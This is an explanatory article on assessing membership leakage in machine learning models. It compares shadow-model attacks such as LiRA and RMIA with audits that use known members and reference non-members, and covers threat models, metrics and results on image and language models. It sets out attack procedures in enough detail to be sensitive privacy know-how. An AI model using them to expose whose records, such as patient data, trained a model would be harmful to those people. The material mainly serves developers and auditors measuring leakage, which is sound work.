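# Assessing a Model's Membership Leakage with Reference Non-Members Instead of Shadow Models: Threat Models and Their Assumptions

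## Membership leakage and what an assessor can know

Membership inference is the task of working out, from a trained machine learning model's behaviour, whether a particular record (such as a photograph, an email or a hospital chart) was in its training data. Records in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. Models usually behave a little differently on members, for instance by predicting them with more confidence, and membership leakage is the extent to which that difference reveals which records are members.

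A membership inference attack is a procedure that guesses whether a record was in a model's training set, and the model it examines is called the target model. Intruders are not the only people who run these attacks. Developers and auditors also use them to find out how much a model leaks before it is released. They use two main methods. In the first, they train extra models that imitate the target, known as shadow models, and learn from them how to recognise members. In the second, they use only the target and compare its behaviour on records that were in the training set with its behaviour on records that were not.

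Membership inference was studied in genomics before it was used on neural networks. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces it to Homer and colleagues, who showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a specific genome was in the database behind them. In such an attack, the attacker already holds the record and learns only that it was in the collection, so the harm depends on what the collection is.

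The standard example comes from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the attack to machine learning. Suppose researchers train a model on the clinical records of people with a certain disease to work out drug doses. Anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training data has learned that the patient has the disease. Against models trained on hospital discharge records from Texas, the paper's attack classified membership correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The EDPB (2026), the board of European data-protection regulators, gives a milder example in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, in which someone works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club that Alex is a member.

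Membership inference leaves out much of what people mean by a loss of privacy. If a model learns a link between a visible trait and a genetic disposition to some illness, anyone can use it to draw conclusions about every person with the trait, including people whose data the developer never had. Shokri and colleagues set such inferences aside, because any useful model permits them, and asked what a model reveals about its members beyond what it reveals about everyone else in the population. The EDPB makes the same distinction and proposes testing it by producing the output with and without a person's records, then checking whether the inference about that person works only when the records are included. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a membership inference attack puts this comparison into practice.

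### The guessing game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the problem as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, one that was not in the training set.
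3. The challenger hands the record to the attacker, together with its correct label.
4. The attacker may query the model and may draw further records from the population. The attacker then answers "member" or "non-member".

In the membership game, a fair coin decides whether the attacker is given a member or a non-member. An attacker who knows nothing therefore wins half the time, and any excess over half is leakage that this attacker can find. Members and non-members come from the same population, so the record alone doesn't reveal membership, and any advantage over guessing must come from the model. Outside the game, members and non-members may come from different populations and may not be equally likely, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring leakage.

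Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, use a version of the membership inference game in which the challenger gives the attacker a batch of members and non-members, and the attacker returns the records they think are members. The game can then specify whether the attacker may train models after seeing the batch, which they call the adaptive setting, or only before. They regard the non-adaptive setting as the realistic one, since few attackers would train new models for every batch.

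The attacker's main clue is the loss, the number that training reduces. A classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and its loss on a record is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training makes many small changes to the model's weights, its internal numbers, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a handful of training records. This lowers the loss on members directly, but lowers the loss on non-members only to the extent that what the model learns also applies to them. The simplest attack, which Carlini and colleagues credit to Yeom and colleagues, calls any record with a loss below some threshold a member.

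### Measuring how well an attack works

Most attacks give each record a score and flag it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test set that is half members and half non-members.

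Positive predictive value (PPV), which Shokri and colleagues call precision, is the probability that a flagged record really is a member. An attack with a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.1%, tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, flags 100 members and 10 non-members. Its PPV is about 91%, although it misses 99% of the members. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because, unlike PPV, they don't depend on how common members are among the records tested.

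"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" argues that average-case metrics measure privacy risk poorly. It compares an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on the rest with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time on anybody. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but the first is a serious breach for the people it identifies, while the second is useless. AUC has a similar flaw, since more than half of it can come from thresholds that wrongly flag most non-members, which no sensible attacker would use.

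Then they show the problem on a real model, an image classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with another 25,000 as non-members. The loss-threshold attack reached a balanced accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, only 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1% it found 0% of the members. It was good at identifying non-members, since every image in the 1% with the highest loss was one.

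A low loss does not by itself show that a record was in the training data, because some records are easy to classify. Any competent classifier gives a clear picture of a ship a low loss, whether or not it trained on that picture. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, note that an easy non-member can have a lower loss than a hard member. Better attacks therefore calibrate each record's score by comparing it with the score expected if the record had not been in the training data. The methods differ mainly in whether they estimate that expected score from shadow models or from non-members run through the target.

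Loss can also be the wrong signal, making a model that leaks membership look safe. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a form of training in which a small "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's predictions on text that the student writes. Only the teacher sees the reference answer, which might be a confidential clinical annotation. This training never directly minimises the student's loss on the reference answer, so the loss attack on one mathematics model had an AUC of only 0.516. An attack that compared the student's word-by-word probabilities with those of shadow models had an average AUC of 0.875 over fifteen students.

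TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, has since become the usual measure, and Chen and colleagues make it the main metric for audits. It suits cases where a false accusation is harmful. For a copyright owner screening a model for infringing works, they prefer the share of non-members an attack can correctly rule out while missing almost no members. Measuring low error rates takes large samples. An FPR of 0.1% means one false alarm per thousand non-members. With 512 non-members per model, Lu and colleagues instead report TPR at 1% FPR, or about five false alarms.

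Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the outcome of training, which developers usually enforce by adding random noise. Its common form has two parameters, epsilon and delta, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) gives the resulting limit on any attack as a TPR of at most e^epsilon × FPR + delta. With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, no attack with an FPR of 0.1% can find more than about 0.27% of members. With an epsilon of 8, the formula gives a cap above 100%, so it doesn't constrain attacks at that FPR. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant with a single parameter, mu. Under this variant, telling apart models trained with and without a record must be at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on mu,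 both with a standard deviation of 1.

### Attackers and assessors

The attacker in the game can be an outsider or an assessor. An outsider attacks a deployed model to learn something about particular people and does not know who was in the training data. An assessor, meaning the developer or an auditor, usually works before deployment, has the list of members, and simulates an attack to find out how well an outsider could do. Mitchell and colleagues give their simulated adversary at least as much power and information as a realistic one might have, so there are some grounds for confidence in a model that withstands it.

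Chen and colleagues call the two situations attack mode and audit mode. In both, the membership list is needed to score the attack afterwards. In audit mode, the assessor may also use the list to choose the attack settings that work best, whereas in attack mode the attacker has to choose settings on other data, often with the help of shadow models. An audit result can therefore overstate what an outsider would achieve with the same method. Chen and colleagues found that many published comparisons mix the two modes, so they built an audit version and an attack version of each method to compare methods within the same mode.

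A test can also understate the leakage. Brännvall and colleagues stress that a failed attack may mean that the model leaks little, that the attack was weak, or that the test covered too few records or reported only an average. In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If it is run on 1,000 training records, it will flag about one by chance even if nothing leaks. A few more would not stand out, so leakage that affects several people in a thousand can go unnoticed. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, which Brännvall and colleagues quote, European regulators likewise treat a model that withstands the known attacks as proven only against those attacks.

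The assessor's advantage is temporary. Brännvall and colleagues consider the period before release the best time to gather evidence, because the training data is still available and nobody can repeat the comparison once the developer deletes it. A provider can restrict or withdraw a service that answers queries, though it cannot take back the answers already given. If the weights are released, anyone with a copy can attack them indefinitely, including with methods developed later. For released weights, Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing against a stronger attacker than the expected one, but warn that this margin covers extra information and resources better than new kinds of attack.

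### What a threat model grants

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker has. For membership inference it comes down to eight ingredients.

Model outputs range from a bare label to a full set of probabilities, from which anyone with the correct label can compute the loss. Known members are the part of the training data that the attacker or assessor holds. Reference non-members are records from outside the training set, which show how the target behaves on data it has not seen. An assessor can also create both kinds of record. Mitchell and colleagues insert synthetic records, called canaries, into the training data and keep back a second set from the same source as a control. Training other models takes computing power, further data similar to the target's own, and the recipe, meaning the target's architecture and settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the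 data. The last two ingredients are the weights, which give access to the model's internal values, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

The table shows what each setting usually assumes. "Gray-box" has the sense fixed at the end of this section.

| Ingredient | Black-box outsider | Gray-box | Shadow-model attack | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Yes | Yes, with losses | Yes, usually probabilities | Yes |
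| Known members | No | Some | Not required | Varies by author |
| Reference non-members | No | Yes | Not required separately | Varies by author |
| Data for training other models | No | No | Yes, from a similar population | Often |
| Training recipe | No | No | Yes, or the same training platform | Yes |
| Computing power | For queries | For queries and scoring | For up to hundreds of training runs | For work on the model's internals |
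| Weights | No | No | No | Yes |
| Checkpoints | No | No | No | In some audits |

Many papers nevertheless describe the shadow-model column as black-box, because the attacker only sends queries to the target. For example, the attacker in the original attack by Shokri and colleagues never sees the weights, but knows the architecture and training algorithm or can train models on the same commercial platform that produced the target. Du and colleagues also call their setting black-box, and their attacker can sample from the population behind the training data. The established shadow-model attacks they compare against also need a lot of computing. The recommended number of shadow models is 256, and Du and colleagues put a single run on CIFAR-10 at around six days on an A100, a data-centre chip.

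*ImpMIA* (2025) sets out the usual assumptions in its basic scenario. The attacker knows the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training, and has a pool of candidate records from the same distribution as the training data. The attacker also knows what fraction of the pool are members, often exactly half. The paper describes such knowledge as "rarely available in practice". An outsider may well lack it, but a developer testing its own model has nearly all of it and is limited mainly by the compute needed for the training runs.

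White-box access includes everything a black-box attacker has, but in practice it has added little. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), the best attack depends mainly on the loss, so black-box attacks come close to white-box ones. *ImpMIA* reports from experience that output-based attacks with shadow models are still the strongest of all when their assumptions hold. The comparison of methods therefore relies mostly on outputs and losses.

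### The several meanings of gray-box

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places a whole range of attacks between black-box and white-box. A gray-box attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Other authors each pick out a different part of the range:

- For Wu and Cao, a gray-box attacker can query the model and holds a portion of its training data. They add that some work labelled black-box is really gray-box.
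- Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, count probabilities and losses as black-box, and reserve gray-box for access to the values in a hidden layer.
- For Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, the attacker sees some layers of the network in full while others stay secret.
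- Lu and colleagues mean access to the probability of each word or word fragment. Their attacker also has the starting model, the training configuration and similar data. Seeing only the generated text is their black-box setting.
- In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), the gray-box attacker knows the learning algorithm and architecture, but has neither the weights nor the exact training set.

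One paper's black-box attacker can have more access than another's gray-box attacker. Liao and colleagues let a black-box attacker see losses, while Lu and colleagues call an attack gray-box even if it uses only word probabilities. The meaning of "white-box" varies too. The definitions from NIST and from Wu and Cao include the full training data, although Wu and Cao note that an attacker who has all of it has no need to infer membership. In *LeakBoost* (2026), the white-box attacker has the architecture and weights but no training records. In *Beyond Membership* (2025), which audits differential privacy, white-box means access to the intermediate models from training, and even the black-box auditor may insert records into the training data.

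In the comparison that follows, black-box access means only being able to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access means access to the weights and internal values. Gray-box access means queries that return outputs and losses, together with a subset of the training data and a set of reference non-members. This is closest to Wu and Cao's usage, with the non-members added. An assessor with gray-box access needs no shadow models, because the known members show how the target behaves on its training data. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) classifies this shortcut as black-box access with partial training data.

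## The case for shadow models

An assessor who has the list of members could compare the target model's behaviour on members and non-members without training shadow models. People who favour shadow models argue that this comparison can miss leakage. Finding no leakage is reassuring only if the attack was strong, so an assessment should use the strongest attack known. Carlini and colleagues point out that some training methods are considered private only because they resisted older attacks, and that a stronger attack might succeed against them. They prefer attacks that are "strong (even if slow)" to quick, weak ones.

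The target model alone is not enough to calibrate a member's score, because it trained on that record and an assessor can't tell from it how the record would have scored otherwise. The assessor can observe both outcomes by training some shadow models with the record and others without it.

Overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data, takes almost no compute to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to membership leakage. Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in many configurations and found that those with larger gaps tended to leak more. But some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in how many members an attack could find at an FPR of 0.1%.

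### The first shadow models

Shokri and colleagues reasoned that similar models, trained on similar data by the same service, behave in similar ways. Their attacker trains several shadow models and so knows which records each one trained on. The attacker runs each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of records it was not trained on, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". A classifier called the attack model learns from these labelled outputs to tell the two groups apart. The attacker trains a separate attack model for each label the target can predict. To test a record, the attacker gives the attack model the target's output on that record.

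Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Leaks*, removed the requirements of this attack one at a time. They first reduced the number of models. Against a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one shadow model and one attack model reached a precision of 0.95 and a TPR of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the original method, which used 10 shadow models and 100 attack models. They then dropped the need for similar data. An attack model that had learned from a shadow model of newsgroup posts reached a precision of 0.94 and a TPR of 0.93 against the photograph classifier. Their last attacker trained no models and flagged a record as a member whenever the target's highest probability passed a threshold. They set the threshold by sending the target random inputs as stand-ins for non-members. This attacker did only slightly worse than the others on most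 datasets.

The CIFAR-100 classifier was easy to attack because its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on its training data than on new data, so these results may not show that shadow models are dispensable. The shadow models also taught the attack model only what members look like in general, which may be why one did as well as ten. Carlini and colleagues later reran the method of Shokri and colleagues on classifiers that generalized much better. With 256 shadow models and an FPR of 0.1%, it found 0.3% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, while their own attack found 8.4% and 27.6%. The difference was much smaller in balanced accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 59.6% for the older attack and 63.8% for the new one.

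### LiRA, step by step

The newer attack is LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, which uses shadow models to build a separate comparison for every record. It tests two hypotheses, that the target trained on the record and that it did not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any given FPR uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for a whole neural network, so LiRA reduces the network to a single number, its score on the record. The lemma does not guarantee that this simplified test is the best, so better attacks may exist.

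1. **Score.** Take the probability p that a model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to log-odds: score = log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2 and 0.99 gives about 4.6. Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, which the third step needs.
2. **Shadow models.** Train N shadow models on random halves of a pool of records, so that each record is in the training data of half of them. The models that trained on a given record are its IN models, and the rest are its OUT models. The same N models serve every record in the pool.
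3. **Bell curves.** Score the record on all its IN models, and fit a bell curve (a Gaussian, or normal, distribution) to the results by taking their mean μ_in and variance σ²_in. Do the same for the OUT models to get μ_out and σ²_out.
4. **Ratio.** Score the record on the target. If the score is s, the likelihood ratio is Λ = p(s | μ_in, σ²_in) / p(s | μ_out, σ²_out), the height of the IN curve at s divided by the height of the OUT curve. A high ratio points to membership.

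The bell curves matter most at low FPRs. For an FPR of 0.1%, an assessor needs to know the score that only one OUT model in a thousand would exceed, and a few hundred shadow models are too few to find it by counting. A fitted curve can estimate that score, provided the real scores follow the curve that far into the tail.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack contributes on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%. They started with the loss-threshold attack, which had a TPR of 0%. Giving each record its own threshold, midway between its average IN and OUT losses, raised the TPR to 1.7%. Log-odds scores raised it to 1.9%, and fitting the curves raised it to 5.6%. It reached 8.4% when they also queried the target with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture, since the target had trained on such copies too. Gains diminished beyond 64 shadow models. With fewer, the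 attack weakened quickly, because a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of a record's variance. In that case, estimating one variance for all records works better.

This full version is the online attack. An outsider who uses it has to train new models after learning which records to test, because the IN models must include those records. The offline version trains only OUT models, which an attacker can do in advance. It asks how likely a non-member would be to score as high as the record does on the target:

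Λ_offline = 1 − Pr[Z > s], where Z follows the bell curve with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out.

The probability in the formula is the tail probability, the area under the OUT curve to the right of s. Subtracting it from 1 gives a higher value to examples that are more likely to be members.

A hypothetical example shows why the comparison has to be specific to each record. The target model gives three records the same score of 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.993 on the correct label. All the score distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

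| Record | OUT mean | IN mean | Tail probability (offline) | Likelihood ratio (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0.00135 | about 55 |
| B | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | about 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 0.00135 | about 0.03 |

Records A and B both score 5 on the target model. Record A would normally score about 2 on a model that had not trained on it, so its score is three standard deviations higher than expected, which would happen by chance about once in 740 times. Record B is an easy record that scores about 5 on any competent model, so half of all non-members like it would score at least as high. A threshold on the raw score flags either both records or neither. The offline attack separates them because it compares each record's score with the scores that record gets on models that had not trained on it.

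The IN models change the result for record C. Its score of 5 is too high for a typical non-member, which would score about 2, so the offline attack rates it as suspicious as A. But models trained on C usually give it a score of about 9, which is even further from 5 than 2 is. The online attack therefore rates C as about 30 times likelier to be a non-member than a member.

Researchers disagree about how much weaker the offline attack is than the online one. Carlini and colleagues found that its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the same published code and found a much larger gap. On CIFAR-10, offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.55 and online LiRA 0.72. *ImpMIA* reports a similar drop, from a TPR of 5.28% online to 1.94% offline at an FPR of 0.01%. An assessor who wants the strongest result therefore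 has good reason to train IN models as well.

### RMIA: fewer shadow models, more reference non-members

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed their Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) for people who can train only a few shadow models, which the paper calls reference models. RMIA uses reference non-members to compensate for having so few.

RMIA begins by calculating a ratio for the record x under test:

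r(x) = (the target's probability for x's correct label) / (the average of that probability over the shadow models).

A ratio r(x) well above 1 means the target fits record x unusually well. To judge how unusual that is, RMIA calculates the same ratio r(z) for each reference non-member z. The membership score is the share of reference non-members for which r(x) is at least γ times r(z), where γ is a setting of 1 or more.

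Suppose the target gives a record a probability of 0.9 and the shadow models give it 0.6 on average, so its ratio is 1.5. If 990 of 1,000 reference non-members have ratios of 1.5 or less, the record's score at γ = 1 is 0.99. An assessor who flags every record that scores at least 0.99 should wrongly flag about 1% of non-members, and can therefore set the FPR in advance.

RMIA also has an offline version, which uses only OUT models and scales up their average to allow for the higher probabilities that IN models would have given. With one shadow model on CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 0.69, against 0.53 for offline LiRA. With 127 shadow models, its AUC rose only to 0.72, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.01% rose from 1.19% to 4.18%. The attack also needs a fair number of reference non-members. In a separate test of the online version, 2,500 of them, a tenth of the size of the training set, gave nearly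 the same AUC as 25,000.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues conclude that RMIA beats LiRA at any computing budget, but others have not found this. *ImpMIA* compared the two online attacks on CINIC-10, a larger dataset that adds ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 0.01%, LiRA found 7.59% of members and RMIA only 0.24%, whereas Zarifzadeh and colleagues had reported 4.43% for LiRA and 6.77% for RMIA on the same dataset. *ImpMIA* attributes the difference to its own training set-up, and reports that small mismatches in architecture or learning rate severely weakened RMIA. An assessor who wants the strongest attack can't pick it from the literature alone, and should run both.

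### Shadow models for language models

Until recently, nobody had tried attacks this strong on sizeable language models, because even one shadow model is expensive to train. Researchers used weaker attacks without shadow models, which often did no better than guessing, so it was unclear whether the models leaked little or the attacks were poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to try to settle this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

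Their models followed the design of GPT-2, had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and were trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. For a training set of N documents, they took a pool of 2N and trained each of 128 shadow models on a random half, so each document was in the training data of about 64 models. The largest pool held about 100 million documents, around a thousand times more than in earlier studies. They matched the amount of text to the size of each model, using a published rule for the best use of computing power, and made one pass over the text, as is common in large training runs.

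LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. Its AUC ranged from 0.547 for the 489-million-parameter model to 0.699 for the 85-million-parameter model. The largest model's AUC was 0.553, but leakage did not fall steadily with size. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training set of a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Half of the pool were members, so random picks would have found about 500.

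Training repeatedly on the same data greatly increased leakage. The attack on a model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the data. When Hayes and colleagues halved the data and trained the model on it twice, the AUC rose to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 documents, members could be identified almost perfectly after 13 passes. The low figures therefore apply to single-pass training, and leakage could be far higher for a model that makes many passes over a small, sensitive collection.

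Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting, though "bound" is too strong for an experimental result that a better attack might exceed. But they used LiRA to show that the language models leaked, which weaker attacks had left in doubt, and that the leakage was modest under typical training conditions. This is the best evidence for the case for shadow models. Without a strong attack for comparison, an assessor who gets a low figure can't tell whether the model leaks little or the attack is weak.

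The results were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues tested each member on 64 target models and recorded the membership probability LiRA assigned. This probability had an average standard deviation of 0.143 across targets and was close to 0.5 for many documents, so a different random seed could change whether LiRA classified a document as a member. An audit of one finished model therefore covers only that model, and a second training run on the same data might expose other people.

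They also compared LiRA with RMIA. For a 140-million-parameter model, LiRA did better with one or two shadow models, RMIA did better with four to sixteen, and LiRA did better again with more. The number of reference non-members also limited RMIA. Its score is a fraction of them, so 10,000 reference non-members allow only about 10,000 different scores, which is too coarse for FPRs far below one in 10,000.

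### When the assumptions fail

A shadow model is useful only to the extent that it behaves as the target would have. That requires training data from the same source, a similar architecture and a similar training recipe. Carlini and colleagues tested how far each can differ from the target's. Overlap between the shadow models' training data and the target's made no difference, as long as both came from the same source. When the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object, the TPR at low FPRs fell.

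LiRA still worked when the shadow models were not trained exactly like the target model. It did best when the attacker guessed the architecture correctly, but a similar architecture did nearly as well, and the choice of optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, had little effect. Correctly guessing how the developer had altered the training images mattered most. Against a publicly available CIFAR-10 model that the team had not trained, using shadow models of a slightly different size lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from about 5% to about 4%.

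*ImpMIA* tested the assumptions more harshly on CINIC-10. In one condition, the attacker trained shadow models with the wrong batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and for 100 passes over the data instead of the target's 400. In another, two-fifths of the candidate records came from a different dataset. In a third, the attacker assumed that half of the candidates were members when fewer than a third were. The paper's own attack, which it compared with LiRA, needs no shadow models but does need the target's weights and a pool containing at least part of the training data. It looks for the records whose combined influence on the weights best reproduces them.

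| What the attacker gets wrong | LiRA, TPR at 0.01% FPR | *ImpMIA*'s attack, TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| Training recipe | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Source of the data | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| Share of members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA lost about a quarter of its detections when the recipe was wrong and about half when the data was wrong. With all three wrong, it lost 70%, or 87% at an FPR of zero. The weights-based attack seems to improve in the last two rows, but the paper suggests that this is partly because those tests include more non-members, which allows a few more false alarms at the same FPR.

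On CIFAR-10, when all of the attacker's assumptions were wrong, LiRA's AUC, which measures average performance, rose from 0.75 to 0.80, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.01% fell from 5.28% to 0.55%. AUC rose because many of the non-members now came from another dataset and were easy to rule out, which didn't help the attacker identify members with confidence.

### Audits by the developer

Developers know their model's training recipe and members, so they can meet most of the assumptions that are difficult for an outsider. *ImpMIA* removed this knowledge, so its results are much stronger evidence against LiRA as an outsider's tool than as an audit tool. When the attacker's assumptions were all correct, which is the condition closest to an internal audit, LiRA found more members than the weights-based attack on all three datasets.

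A developer also avoids the main drawback of the online attack. An outsider might have to train new IN models each time a new record to test arrives, but a developer knows from the start which records to test and can train one set of shadow models to cover them all. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* that researchers recommend this adaptive setting for audits that aim to find the worst-case leakage.

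The same paper shows how quickly the strongest attack can change. Its cascading attack runs LiRA or a similar method, treats as members the records it is most confident about, and trains new shadow models that include them. These models then help classify the remaining records. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this raised LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.001% more than fivefold. Even a careful shadow-model audit therefore gives only a lower bound on leakage.

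An audit with shadow models may also give a higher leakage figure than any outsider could reach. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier evaluations often overstated LiRA by attacking overconfident models, though they acknowledge that it is widely regarded as the state of the art when there are enough shadow models. Those who favour shadow models see the excess as a safety margin. The margin may be small if the outsider has similar data, because having only a roughly correct guess at the architecture weakened the attack very little in tests by Carlini and colleagues.

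A developer who knows the training recipe may still lack spare data. To train shadow models on random halves of a pool and keep them the same size as the target's training set, the developer needs as many unused records as training records. A developer who trained the target on nearly all its data will have few OUT models for each record. Carlini and colleagues faced this problem with the public CIFAR-10 model, which was trained on 50,000 of the 60,000 available pictures. Each picture had on average 213 IN models and 43 OUT models. The attack still worked when they estimated one variance for all pictures.

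The largest obstacle is the compute needed for training, which grows with every shadow model. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. *ImpMIA* took about 48 hours to train its 256 on a single graphics processor, because it trained each for 400 passes over the data. This is a small amount of compute for a hospital that trains a modest classifier on patient records. For a commercial language model, 128 more training runs of the same size would take 128 times the compute used to train the model. If the developer has only adapted an existing model to its own data, only the adaptation has to be repeated for each shadow model, which usually takes far less compute than training from scratch.

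A few shadow models can still recover much of the signal, although researchers have also proposed substitutes that need none. In tests by Hayes and colleagues on the 140-million-parameter model, RMIA with four shadow models had an AUC of 0.643, while LiRA with 128 had 0.683. Random guessing gives 0.5, so RMIA achieved more than three-quarters of LiRA's gain over chance with far fewer shadow models. However, AUC averages over all FPRs, and an attack with only four shadow models is likely to miss more members at low FPRs, where an audit looks for the most exposed people.

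## The case for known members and reference non-members

Shokri and colleagues needed shadow models because their attacker did not know which records were in the target's training set. A developer already has that list, so does not need shadow models.

Direct measurement also tests the model that people will use. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes several versions of the guessing game, including one in which the target and its training set stay the same in every round and only the tested record changes. That version measures how much one particular model leaks, which is what a developer needs to know before releasing it. Ye and colleagues expect a threshold from other models to cause more errors than one from the target's own losses, because other models only approximate the target.

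Scoring the whole training set once takes less compute than one pass of training. Training on a record requires running it through the model and then working backwards to adjust the weights, while scoring it requires only the first step. For a model that made 100 passes over its data, scoring the training set takes under 1% of the compute needed to train a single shadow model. The developer also needs no training recipe, which helps if the code has changed or if a supplier trained the model.

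### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of known members from the training set. Collect reference non-members from the same source, ideally records that the developer set aside before training.
2. Run every record through the target and note its loss, or another score such as the log-odds.
3. Divide the non-members at random into a setting part and a scoring part. If the attack learns from members too, divide them in the same way.
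4. Choose a target FPR, such as 0.1%, and find the threshold that gives this rate on the setting part.
5. Apply the threshold to the scoring part. The share of non-members that pass is the FPR, and the share of members that pass is the TPR.

A true-positive rate or false-positive rate means little without the other. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (Archbold, Hassan et al., 2026) reports an attack on classifiers of protest photographs. Against the versions trained with differential privacy, the attack found every member, but only because it flagged essentially every photograph. Its false-positive rate was therefore close to 100%, and it could not distinguish members from non-members.

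### Why the scoring records must be fresh

An assessor can't use the same records to set up an attack and to measure how well it works. Suppose an assessor has 1,000 non-members and flags only records whose loss is lower than all of theirs. The FPR on those 1,000 records is zero, whatever the model. But a new non-member has about one chance in 1,001 of having a loss lower than all of theirs, so the true FPR is around 0.1% and could be two or three times that.

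The same thing happens when an assessor tries many attacks and reports the best. If 20 independent attacks that are right half the time on average are run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, each attack's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will typically be right about 52% of the time. On fresh records it would fall back to 50%. Attacks that train a classifier are at the greatest risk, because a flexible classifier can memorise which of its own training records were members and score close to 100% on them, even if the target leaks nothing.

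Many published evaluations try every threshold on the test records and plot the resulting curve. Ye and colleagues object that a real attacker has to settle on one threshold, so they choose theirs for a given FPR before looking at the test records. An assessor who wants a worst case may use the membership list to pick the best settings, which Chen and colleagues allow in audit mode. The assessor then tests those settings on fresh records.

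### A threshold from the average training loss

The simplest method needs only one number from training, the average loss on the training set. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, call a record a member if the target's loss on it is below that average. A developer can read the average from the training logs, and an outsider may have it too because developers often publish it. Each test takes one query.

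Yeom and colleagues compared their results with those of the shadow-model attack by Shokri and colleagues, using equal numbers of members and non-members. Both attacks found more than 99% of the members. The last column of the table shows the average-loss attack's FPR, calculated from its precision as FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision.

| Dataset | Precision, average-loss threshold | Precision, shadow models | Implied FPR, average-loss threshold |
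|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 | about 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 | about 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 | about 14% |

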